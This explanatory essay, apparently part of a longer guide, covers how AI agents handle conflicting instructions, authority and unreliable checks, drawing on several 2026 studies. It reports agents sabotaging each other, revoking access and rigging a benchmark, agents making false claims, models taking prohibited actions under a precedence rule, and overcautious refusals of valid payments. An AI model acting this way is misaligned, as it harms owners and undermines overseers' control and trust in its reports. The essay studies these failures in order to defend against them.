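Each adviser is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give a group complete and consistent views while meeting three conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, count all members equally, and decide every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

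The agent could therefore let the advisers vote on each premise and draw the conclusion itself, or let them vote only on the action. The table shows how often each method would lead to deletion if each adviser judged each premise independently and was right 80% of the time.

| True state | Vote on the action | Vote on the premises | Perfect check of both premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | 70% | 80% | 100% |
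| Only one is true | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Neither is true | 0.5% | 1% | 0% |

Voting on the action is more cautious because an adviser who doubts either premise votes to keep the table. This prevents some wrong deletions but also blocks more correct ones.

The agent learns far more from the advisers' reasons than from their recommendations alone. Suppose each premise is as likely to be true as false beforehand. A two-to-one vote in favor of each premise then makes it 80% likely, so both are true with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. An agent that heard only "delete", "keep" and "keep" would put that probability at 24%, because it wouldn't know that B and C objected for different reasons and that each rejected the other's objection.

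With the earlier figures of $100 for a wrong deletion and $50 for holding, the agent that heard the reasons expects to lose $36 by deleting the table, so without a check it should go ahead. The agent that heard only the recommendations expects to lose $76, so it should hold. Checking first is better than deleting or holding without a check. If each premise takes a $1 query and the agent runs the second only if the first finds a backup, the expected loss is $1 + 0.8 × $1 + 0.36 × $50 = $19.80.

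### Which instruction do models follow?

Models often follow one instruction over another because of where it appears in the prompt. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models up to five instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the same field names. They kept the wording fixed and varied the order, the type of message and the label naming the source. Most of the models ran both with and without step-by-step thinking, for a total of 26 configurations. A program scored 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the conflicting instructions.

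| Instruction | How often it won |
|---|---|
| First of two in the same message | 72–95% |
| First of two in separate messages | 23–63% |
| Operator's instruction, sent first, against a later one: Qwen 3 models | 6–17% |
| The same, Qwen 3.5 models | 12–42% |
| The same, gpt-oss models | 63% and 76% |

The operator, whoever set up the service, puts its instructions in the system message, which is supposed to outrank the rest of the conversation. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow this ranking, and they mostly did. The Qwen models usually followed the later instruction instead.

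Putting an instruction in the system message could even make it less effective. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the agent followed the operator's instruction over a conflicting one 6 to 49 points less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. But the system message also contains the tool descriptions, so moving the instruction also changed its position relative to them.

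Based on these results, if an orchestrator pastes two advisers' instructions into one message, the executing agent will probably follow the first, but if it forwards them separately, many models will follow the second. The agent's action could depend on which adviser happens to finish first.

Stating which instruction has priority helps, but models don't always follow the ranking. When each instruction carried a priority number, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B followed the higher-priority one in 76% of the replies that followed either instruction without thinking, and in 95% with thinking. If replies that followed neither instruction count as failures, no model reached 95%, even with only two priority levels. The tests used mostly single-line instructions and only open-weight models, so the best current models may do better.

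The models almost never mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found that at most 2.92% of the replies that chose between two instructions flagged the disagreement or hedged.

*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) studied conflicts between two sources with no agreed ranking: a memory of what the user had said or done before, and a "skill", a file of procedures written by a developer. For example, the memory might forbid database migrations without the user's approval while the skill required an immediate migration. The study tested three open-weight models on 52 such scenarios under three conditions, for 1,383 completed runs.

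When one source required an action that the other forbade, GPT-OSS-20B obeyed the prohibition in 72% of runs, while Llama 3.3 70B took the forbidden action in 97%. In conflicts about facts or procedures, all three models followed the skill more often when it was closer to the task in the prompt.

Pandey then added a rule that the skill takes precedence in any conflict. With this rule, GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 90% of runs, up from 28%, and stopped to ask the user in 11 runs, down from 31. The rule didn't mention safety or permissions, and a developer might well add it just to settle which server address to use.

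Across all three conditions, the models did not mention the conflict in 89.0% of runs. They acted but mentioned it in 5.1%, and stopped to ask in 5.9%. Pandey's keyword rule may have missed some disclosures. Models also tend to call a tool without writing anything alongside it, so some might have mentioned the conflict later. Even so, an owner can't assume an agent's instructions were consistent just because it reported no conflict.

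### Conflicts that no single agent sees

An agent can't report a conflict between two claims unless it receives both. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical contradictions in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, such as different revenue figures for the same company in different files. Agents had to write a report on anything worrying they found. They ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, and spending was about the same whether they worked alone or in a team.

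| | Single agent | Lead agent may delegate | Lead agent must delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both conflicting figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both figures reached the lead agent | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Report correctly flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When the lead agent had to delegate, it couldn't open the documents and split them among the workers. The team read more of the conflicting figures than a single agent did, but the workers left many of them out of their reports. A worker may see nothing unusual about a figure when the one it conflicts with is in another worker's documents.

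When one worker had read both conflicting figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, the team flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%. Even when both figures reached the lead agent, its report flagged only 6 of 35 conflicts if the figures came from different workers, compared with 52 of 72 if one worker had supplied both.

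Differences in how hard the conflicts were to notice probably don't explain most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues grouped the cases by what the workers happened to read and report, so one group may have had harder conflicts. But a single agent flagged 33.3% and 28.6% on the same two groups, a much smaller difference.

In the backup case, one adviser might find that the backup contains 212 tables while another finds that the database has 213. Each could truthfully report that it saw no problem. The owner could keep the mismatch from being missed by having one adviser compare the two counts, or by letting the executing agent check both sources itself. The delegation policy that performed best in the experiment allowed this kind of overlap.

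### Whose instructions count?

An agent that does notice a conflict needs to know who is entitled to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on this for their models. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the October 2026 revision, which organises the company's rules around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

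Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an instruction with higher authority overrides one with lower authority, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. Tool results, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless somebody with authority has told it to follow them. For example, the model should not delete anything just because a subagent's report, returned as a tool result, says to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the newer one and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

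Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI added a rule in the 2026 version that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating. An orchestrator that may not delete data also may not have a subagent delete it. OpenAI also wants the model to ask for clarification when it needs to. Newsroom America reports new guidance on using memories and other context as evidence of what people want. This would help with some of Pandey's conflicts, since a remembered habit is weaker evidence than a current request. But a standing prohibition such as "never migrate without my approval" is itself an instruction.

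Anthropic's constitution ranks Claude's principals in roughly the order Anthropic, operators, users, although users have some protections that operators can't remove. An operator can also divide authority among users, for example by putting one in charge of design and another in charge of resources. If an operator gives conflicting instructions and one is more permissive, Claude should generally follow the more cautious one. Claude should treat instructions from any agent that isn't a principal only as information, just as it treats a subagent's report.

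The two companies' rules could lead to different actions. Suppose a developer writes "never delete customer data" and in a later message writes "delete old tables". Under OpenAI's rule for instructions at the same level, the model follows the later one if it really replaces the first, while under Anthropic's it follows the more cautious one. A careful model might ask the developer under either rule, because it isn't clear that the developer meant the second instruction to cover customer data.

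These rules rank people and roles, so they don't establish facts. The owner has the authority to order the deletion but may be wrong about whether the backup has finished. If two advisers without authority disagree about the backup, neither company's ranking helps.

### When does departing from an order serve the principal better?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a simpler conflict between a person's order and what a robot infers the person wants. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. A robot that learns those preferences from many orders can average out the mistakes and so serve the person better than a robot that obeys each order literally. If the person never makes mistakes, a robot can't do better than to obey.

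However, the robot can do worse than an obedient one if its model of the person leaves out something the person cares about or misjudges how often the person makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot lean towards obedience but sometimes depart from orders.

Their comparison doesn't include the option of asking the owner to reconsider. To see how asking might change the result, suppose 90% of the owner's orders serve the owner's interests. Suppose also that the agent has its own view of the best action, that its mistakes are independent of the owner's, and that the owner always gives the right answer when asked to reconsider. The table shows how often the agent takes the right action under these assumptions.

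| How often the agent's own view is right | Always obey | Always follow its own view | Ask when the two disagree | Questions per 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 14 |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 98% | 26 |

An agent that thinks it is in the first row but is in the second will harm the owner by following its own view. For example, it might have a good record with database tables but know nothing about the audit. Asking works well in both rows, although a real owner won't always have time to answer or get the answer right.

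The companies' rules are closer to the "ask" column than to Milli and colleagues' robot. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to help users think through a choice, but not to act on its own guess about what they will conclude. Anthropic wants Claude to disagree by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for authorisation or declining to take part. Both companies also want people to keep control of AI systems even when a model might occasionally choose better, a reason the calculation doesn't include.

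### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic ran an experiment in which three agents were told to migrate the same program to different languages. It ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long. Ranking the instructions could not settle the conflict, because every instruction was legitimate.

Once the agents thought the others were sabotaging them, each agent's attempts to protect its own work made the conflict worse. They undid each other's changes, stopped each other's programs, disguised their own programs and revoked each other's access. One agent running on Mythos Preview recognised that revoking the others' access could harm real colleagues, but weighed this against the prospect of an endless fight that would make the service unusable.

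Anthropic counted an episode as a truce if all three agents agreed on a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were never settled. In other episodes, all but one agent gave up.

The 98% figure overstates how well Mythos 5 behaved, because in some of those episodes one agent won by force before restoring the others' access. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, but two hours of sabotage could do a lot of damage to a live service. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

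A truce also doesn't guarantee that the owner gets what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to find which language gave the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their orders. The agent with the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Even a fair tournament would have picked the fastest language, which the owner hadn't asked for. The owner might have preferred a slower one that the staff could maintain.

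The agents could have discovered the conflict at the start by asking each other what their orders were. They still would not have known which language to use, but they would have had a reason to stop before doing any damage.

### Majority, rank, recency or a person?

A majority can be useful evidence about facts if the advisers checked separately, but it is little help in deciding whose goal should prevail. If an owner runs three agents to save storage and one to handle audits, a three-to-one vote for deletion reflects only how many agents the owner assigned to each job. The executing agent should treat the vote as binding only if someone with authority has decided that it is.

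Ranking works better for conflicts of authority, because it is quick and the owner can set the ranks in advance. Models don't reliably follow stated priorities, so a program should apply the ranking where it can, before the instructions reach the agent. The program should still pass on the factual claims behind the overruled instruction. If a low-ranking adviser says "keep the table, because the backup file is empty", the adviser can't overrule the planner, but the agent should check whether the file is empty.

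Pandey's results also suggest that a general rule ranking one source above another should make an exception for prohibitions on irreversible actions. Otherwise the rule may override a limit that the user deliberately set.

When the same person changes an order, the agent can follow the latest one, provided it goes by when the person gave each order. Suppose the owner orders a table deleted on Monday and cancels the order on Tuesday. On Wednesday an adviser reads Monday's ticket and tells the agent to delete the table. The adviser's message is the newest, but it repeats an order the owner has already cancelled. A later order may also leave an earlier one in force. For example, "Free up some disk space" on Tuesday doesn't obviously cancel "keep the audit table" from Monday.

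Asking a person is the best way to settle a conflict between goals, since a database query can't show what the owner wants. Suppose that waiting for the owner's answer costs $50, wrongly deleting a table costs $1,000, and the owner will answer correctly. The agent should then ask before deleting the table if there is more than a 5% chance that the owner wants to keep it. Asking costs less if the agent does other work while it waits, as Anthropic recommends in Claude's constitution.

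The agent should run its checks before it writes to the owner, so that it doesn't ask about facts it can look up. Its message should say who gave each order and how long the decision can wait. In the backup case it could write: "The backup is complete. Monday's order was to delete the old table, but Tuesday's was to keep it for the auditor. The disk has room until Friday, and I'll keep the table until you answer. Do you still want it deleted?"

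## What can a check get wrong or leave unsettled?

The agent tells the owner that "the backup is complete", which it knows only from its query. The cost calculation used one error rate for a noisy check, but a query can mislead the agent in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

### Old readings and changing states

A reading can be out of date when the agent gets it, for example if the query reads a copy of the storage list that the system refreshes once a night. *PCM*, which proposes attaching signed log records to messages, tested its method on 712 false messages. The receiver accepted ten of them, all with genuine but out-of-date records. In five, the sender attached a record of a test suite passing, but the suite had since failed after a change to the code. In the other five, the sender had written a file twice and cited the first version.

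The state can also change after an accurate check. Suppose the query finds the backup at 14:05, a clean-up job removes it at 14:06, and the agent deletes the table at 14:07. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the clean-up job runs once a day at an unpredictable time, the chance that it runs during a two-minute gap is 1 in 720, and the chance for a six-hour gap is 1 in 4. An agent that relies on one query for ten deletions saves nine queries but lengthens the gap before the last deletion.

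*PCM* suggests that receivers refuse evidence that is over a certain age or older than the last change they know of. The age limit should apply to the oldest record in the message, because a sender can always add a newer one. Even recent evidence leaves some risk, so an agent deleting a valuable table should lock the backup until the deletion is finished.

### Tools that report the wrong result

A faulty tool may report success when nothing happened. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how agents respond to such reports. They stopped an agent just after it wrote to a database in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps. They either kept the change or undid it, and gave the model that took over either the tool's success message or a failure message. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed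 the task, averaged over the two models.

| | Tool reported success | Tool reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change was in the database | 49% | 38% |
| The change was missing | 28% | 45% |

Performance was 17 percentage points lower after a false success message than after a true failure message, and 10 points lower after a false failure message than after a true success message. These gaps would have been small if the models had always checked the database before going on. A false failure message also led to duplicated work. When the original step had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message.

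The wording may explain part of the effect, since the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often a brief confirmation. The pattern also extended beyond these two models. Pakhomov and colleagues tested eight, and in six of them the effect of the success message clearly depended on whether the change was really there.

An agent that tests its query on a backup it knows exists should also test it on an invented name, because a faulty tool may return "found" for every name.

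### Looking at the wrong thing

A query can return an accurate answer to the wrong question. For example, a list of files shows that a backup exists, but not that it contains the old table. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses for a year and email each other. The researchers used a program to compare the factual claims in 2,583 emails with the simulation's log.

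Some claims were about whether one agent had transferred products to another. Agents had checked their stock just before making 51% of these false claims, compared with 16% of the true ones. But stock levels show what an agent has now, not whether a past transfer took place. None of the tools kept a history of transfers, so the agents had to rely on their memory and notes.

The agents did have the right tool for checking payments, since their bank account listed recent transactions. Yet they made 73% of their 137 false claims about payments within a simulated day of reading that list. Some may have misread or forgotten what they saw, and others may have lied, since they were competing for profit. Li and colleagues had a model examine summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 emails with false claims. It found no explicit intent to deceive behind any of the emails, but such summaries can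 leave a lot out.

Overall, 44.1% of the claims that agents made right after a relevant check were false, compared with 29.1% of their other claims. Agents may check more often when the facts are confusing, so this difference doesn't show that checking causes errors. Suppose checking reduces the share of false claims from 60% to 50% in confusing situations, and from 20% to 10% in simple ones. If 85% of the checked claims but only 22.5% of the unchecked ones come from confusing situations, then 44% of the checked claims and 29% of the unchecked ones will be false, even though checking reduced errors in both situations.

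After Li and colleagues adjusted for the type of claim and the model that made it, the remaining difference could be due to chance. They couldn't adjust for how confusing each situation was. The agents also rarely checked. Only about a fifth of the emails with a claim that a tool could have settled came right after a check of any such claim.

An executing agent shouldn't trust an adviser's report just because the system's log shows that the adviser ran a query first. The adviser may have listed the wrong folder or misread the result, so a log entry such as "listed the files at 14:05" is useful, but the list itself is much more useful.

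### Records that the adviser wrote

If the executing agent checks a status file that one of its advisers filled in, it is only rereading the adviser's claim. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a lender's AI agent that is forbidden to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. A program can easily read this field, but the agent writes it, so the program would only confirm the agent's own account.

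An agent's wording can make a record of human approval misleading. Under an early draft of the method in *PCM*, a receiver accepted a log entry showing that a person had approved a particular tool call. But agents name their own calls, so an agent could ask to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", get a person's approval, and then present the entry as approval of a refund. The current version also requires the record of what the call was.

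### When does it help to enforce a record?

An agent with a good record of the task state still has to act on it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested this with simulated projects. A user gave the agent a plan, asked for the steps out of order, cancelled one, and sometimes mentioned a finished step again. The agent had to carry out each requested step once, as soon as its prerequisites were done, and repeat a step only if explicitly told to. A project failed if the agent made a single mistake. The table shows the success rates on ten-step projects.

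| What the agent had | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with thinking | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the plan and conversation | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist on every turn | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| A direct instruction on every turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, and a gate that refused wrong steps | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Agents often saw the right answer but failed to act on it. In one project, Qwen3-235B noted that a step was marked as done on the checklist, then repeated the step. It did better with a ledger it kept itself, succeeding 70% of the time, even though nobody verified the entries. An agent may pay more attention to a ledger if it keeps the ledger itself.

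The gate had mixed results on other tasks:

- It helped Qwen3-235B with airline customer service, raising success from 39% to 54%. The model often tried to make changes that the airline's policy forbade, and the gate could recognise these from the policy and the booking data.
- It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B on the same tasks. That model rarely attempted forbidden changes, so the gate could have caught a mistake in only 3.5% of conversations.
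- It hurt Qwen3.6-35B on PM-Bench, where an agent has to notice when something in a text means that a planned action is due. The gate enforced a model's judgment of which actions were due. It refused about 22 actions per run, of which 17 were in fact due, and the score fell from 63% to 55%. Showing the agent the record without enforcing anything raised the score to 72%.

A gate also enforces any errors in its record. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted the record in the simulated projects, an average of 0.8 errors per project cut success from 98% to 72%, and 1.9 errors cut it to 41%. Mistakes about what the user was asking for also lowered success. After another model had reworded the requests, the system still matched about 98% of them to the right step, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%, because one mismatch can ruin a project with dozens of requests. The gate also can't make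 an agent act, so if the record wrongly marks a step as done, the step may never get done.

When a gate refuses an agent's attempt, it should notify the agent immediately. When the gate did not notify Qwen3.6-35B until the next turn, 70 of 86 refused attempts had already produced a reply that read as if the work was done. When the notice came in the same turn, none of the 89 refused attempts produced such a reply. In a multi-agent system, another agent might act on the false reply before the correction arrives.

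### Can models tell what a program can check?

A gate works best with rules that need no interpretation. A program can check that a company has kept its logs for 24 months, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". An agent at a bank may have to follow thousands of rules that somebody else wrote, so its developer may be tempted to let a model decide which ones a program can check.

Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions in this way, and they agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. They often disagreed on conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, where some overestimated what a program could check and others underestimated it. On the lender's rules, all four tended to overestimate it. GPT-4o classified 71% of the lender's conditions that needed judgment as checkable by a program, and Claude Opus, the most cautious of the four, did so for 29%. A newer reasoning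 model did worse than all four, at 92%. On the legal texts, GPT-4o made this mistake only 1% of the time. These percentages are rough because only 24 of the lender's conditions needed judgment, and a language model supplied the reference answers for the legal texts.

Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. When all four agreed that a program could check a condition, they were right 97% of the time on the legal texts and 83% on the lender's rules. Rhodes therefore also tested the checks themselves. Each check had to use only data that the agent couldn't write, respond when that data changed, and give the same result when the record was worded differently. Of the lender's 73 conditions, 20 passed these tests, 3 of them wrongly, while the four models had unanimously approved 41, 7 of them wrongly. The tests led to fewer mistakes mainly because they approved fewer conditions.

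In the backup case, a program can check whether the backup exists and whether any scheduled report reads the old table, but it can't determine whether the company might still need the table. A gate shouldn't treat that last question as answered just because the two checks pass.

### The same message in two worlds

Approvals require a check of both facts and authority. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that receives the message "the expense is approved" in two possible worlds. The official record shows the approval in only one of them, and the agent can't see the record. It can pay, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

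An agent can err by acting when a claim is false or by failing to act when it is true. Zhu and colleagues measured both errors on 60 tasks, each with one version in which the claim was true and one in which it was false. They also varied the prompt's description of the sender.

| Model | What the agent saw | Acted when the claim was false | Failed to act when it was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Unsigned message | 0% | 100% |
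| Claude Sonnet 5 | Sender's identity verified | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Unsigned message | 50% | 43% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Sender's identity verified | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Unsigned message | 98% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Sender's identity verified | 98% | 2% |

In each row, the two error rates must add up to about 100%, because an agent that sees the same thing in both worlds will act equally often in both. If it acts with probability a, its error rates are a and 1 − a. More caution or more trust lowers one rate but raises the other, and the agent can reduce both only with access to the record. Claude Sonnet 5's refusals needn't do much harm, though, since an agent that asks for confirmation may only delay a valid payment.

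Verifying the sender's identity didn't help the models tell true claims from false ones. Nemotron stopped acting whether the claim was true or false. In an earlier test, giving the sender both a verified identity and delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on false claims, and it increased their likelihood of acting on true claims by a similar amount.

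A payment tool can refuse unauthorised requests even if the agent misjudges who has authority. Zhu and colleagues built a tool that acts only on valid signatures from the right people. When the signatures were invalid, Nemotron and Llama requested the action in over half of the trials, but the tool refused every time, as its design guarantees. In the July 2026 incident, an agent mistook another agent's message for authorisation. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks training models to work as subagents made them more likely to defer to other agents.

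A valid signature doesn't make a claim true. Suppose a payment needs signatures from two of three managers. One dishonest manager can't authorise a false claim alone, but two can. In a test with Llama, every false claim went through when enough signers were dishonest, and none did when too few were. The second signature also adds no protection if one person holds two of the signing keys.

### A refund request with its evidence attached

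*PCM* describes a way to give the receiver evidence of both authority and facts. Suppose agent A handles customer service and agent B makes payments. A sends B a request to refund $120 on order 81.

1. A asks for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. Alice, a person with the authority to approve this, agrees to those exact terms.
2. A separate service, the signer, records Alice's approval in a log that A can't edit. It then issues a signed permission with the same terms.
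3. A writes the refund request and attaches the permission and the log records of the approval.
4. The signer signs the whole message, adding the time and a number that lets B recognise a repeat. It refuses to sign if A poses as another agent.
5. B's software verifies the signatures and confirms that the records belong to the log. It also makes sure that the message is meant for B, that B hasn't already received it, and that the request is within the permission's limits.
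6. The software marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. Here it marks Alice's approval as proven and accepts the request.

If A asked for $500, the software would reject the message because the permission limit is $200. If A added "the refund tests passed" without evidence, the software would mark that claim as unproven, and B should treat it only as an unverified statement from A. A's own report of a test result wouldn't count as proof, because a separate service has to run the tests and record the result.

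Of the 712 false messages in the benchmark, the software rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven, and accepted the ten with outdated evidence. A receiver with no such checks would have accepted all 712. Of 83 honest messages, the software accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven, and rejected two. The method's developers chose which kinds of lies to test, so attackers might find others that work better.

Even proven claims leave important questions open. The log can show that a test command succeeded even if the command was set up to run no tests. Alice's approval doesn't show that the customer is owed a refund. Someone who takes control of the signer can produce convincing evidence for any claim.

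The sender also chooses which records to attach, so B can't rule out other relevant events, such as an earlier refund of the same order. The permission limits the amount of each request but apparently not the number of requests, so A might get two $120 refunds within the hour by sending two messages. B should look up order 81 in its own payment records before it pays.
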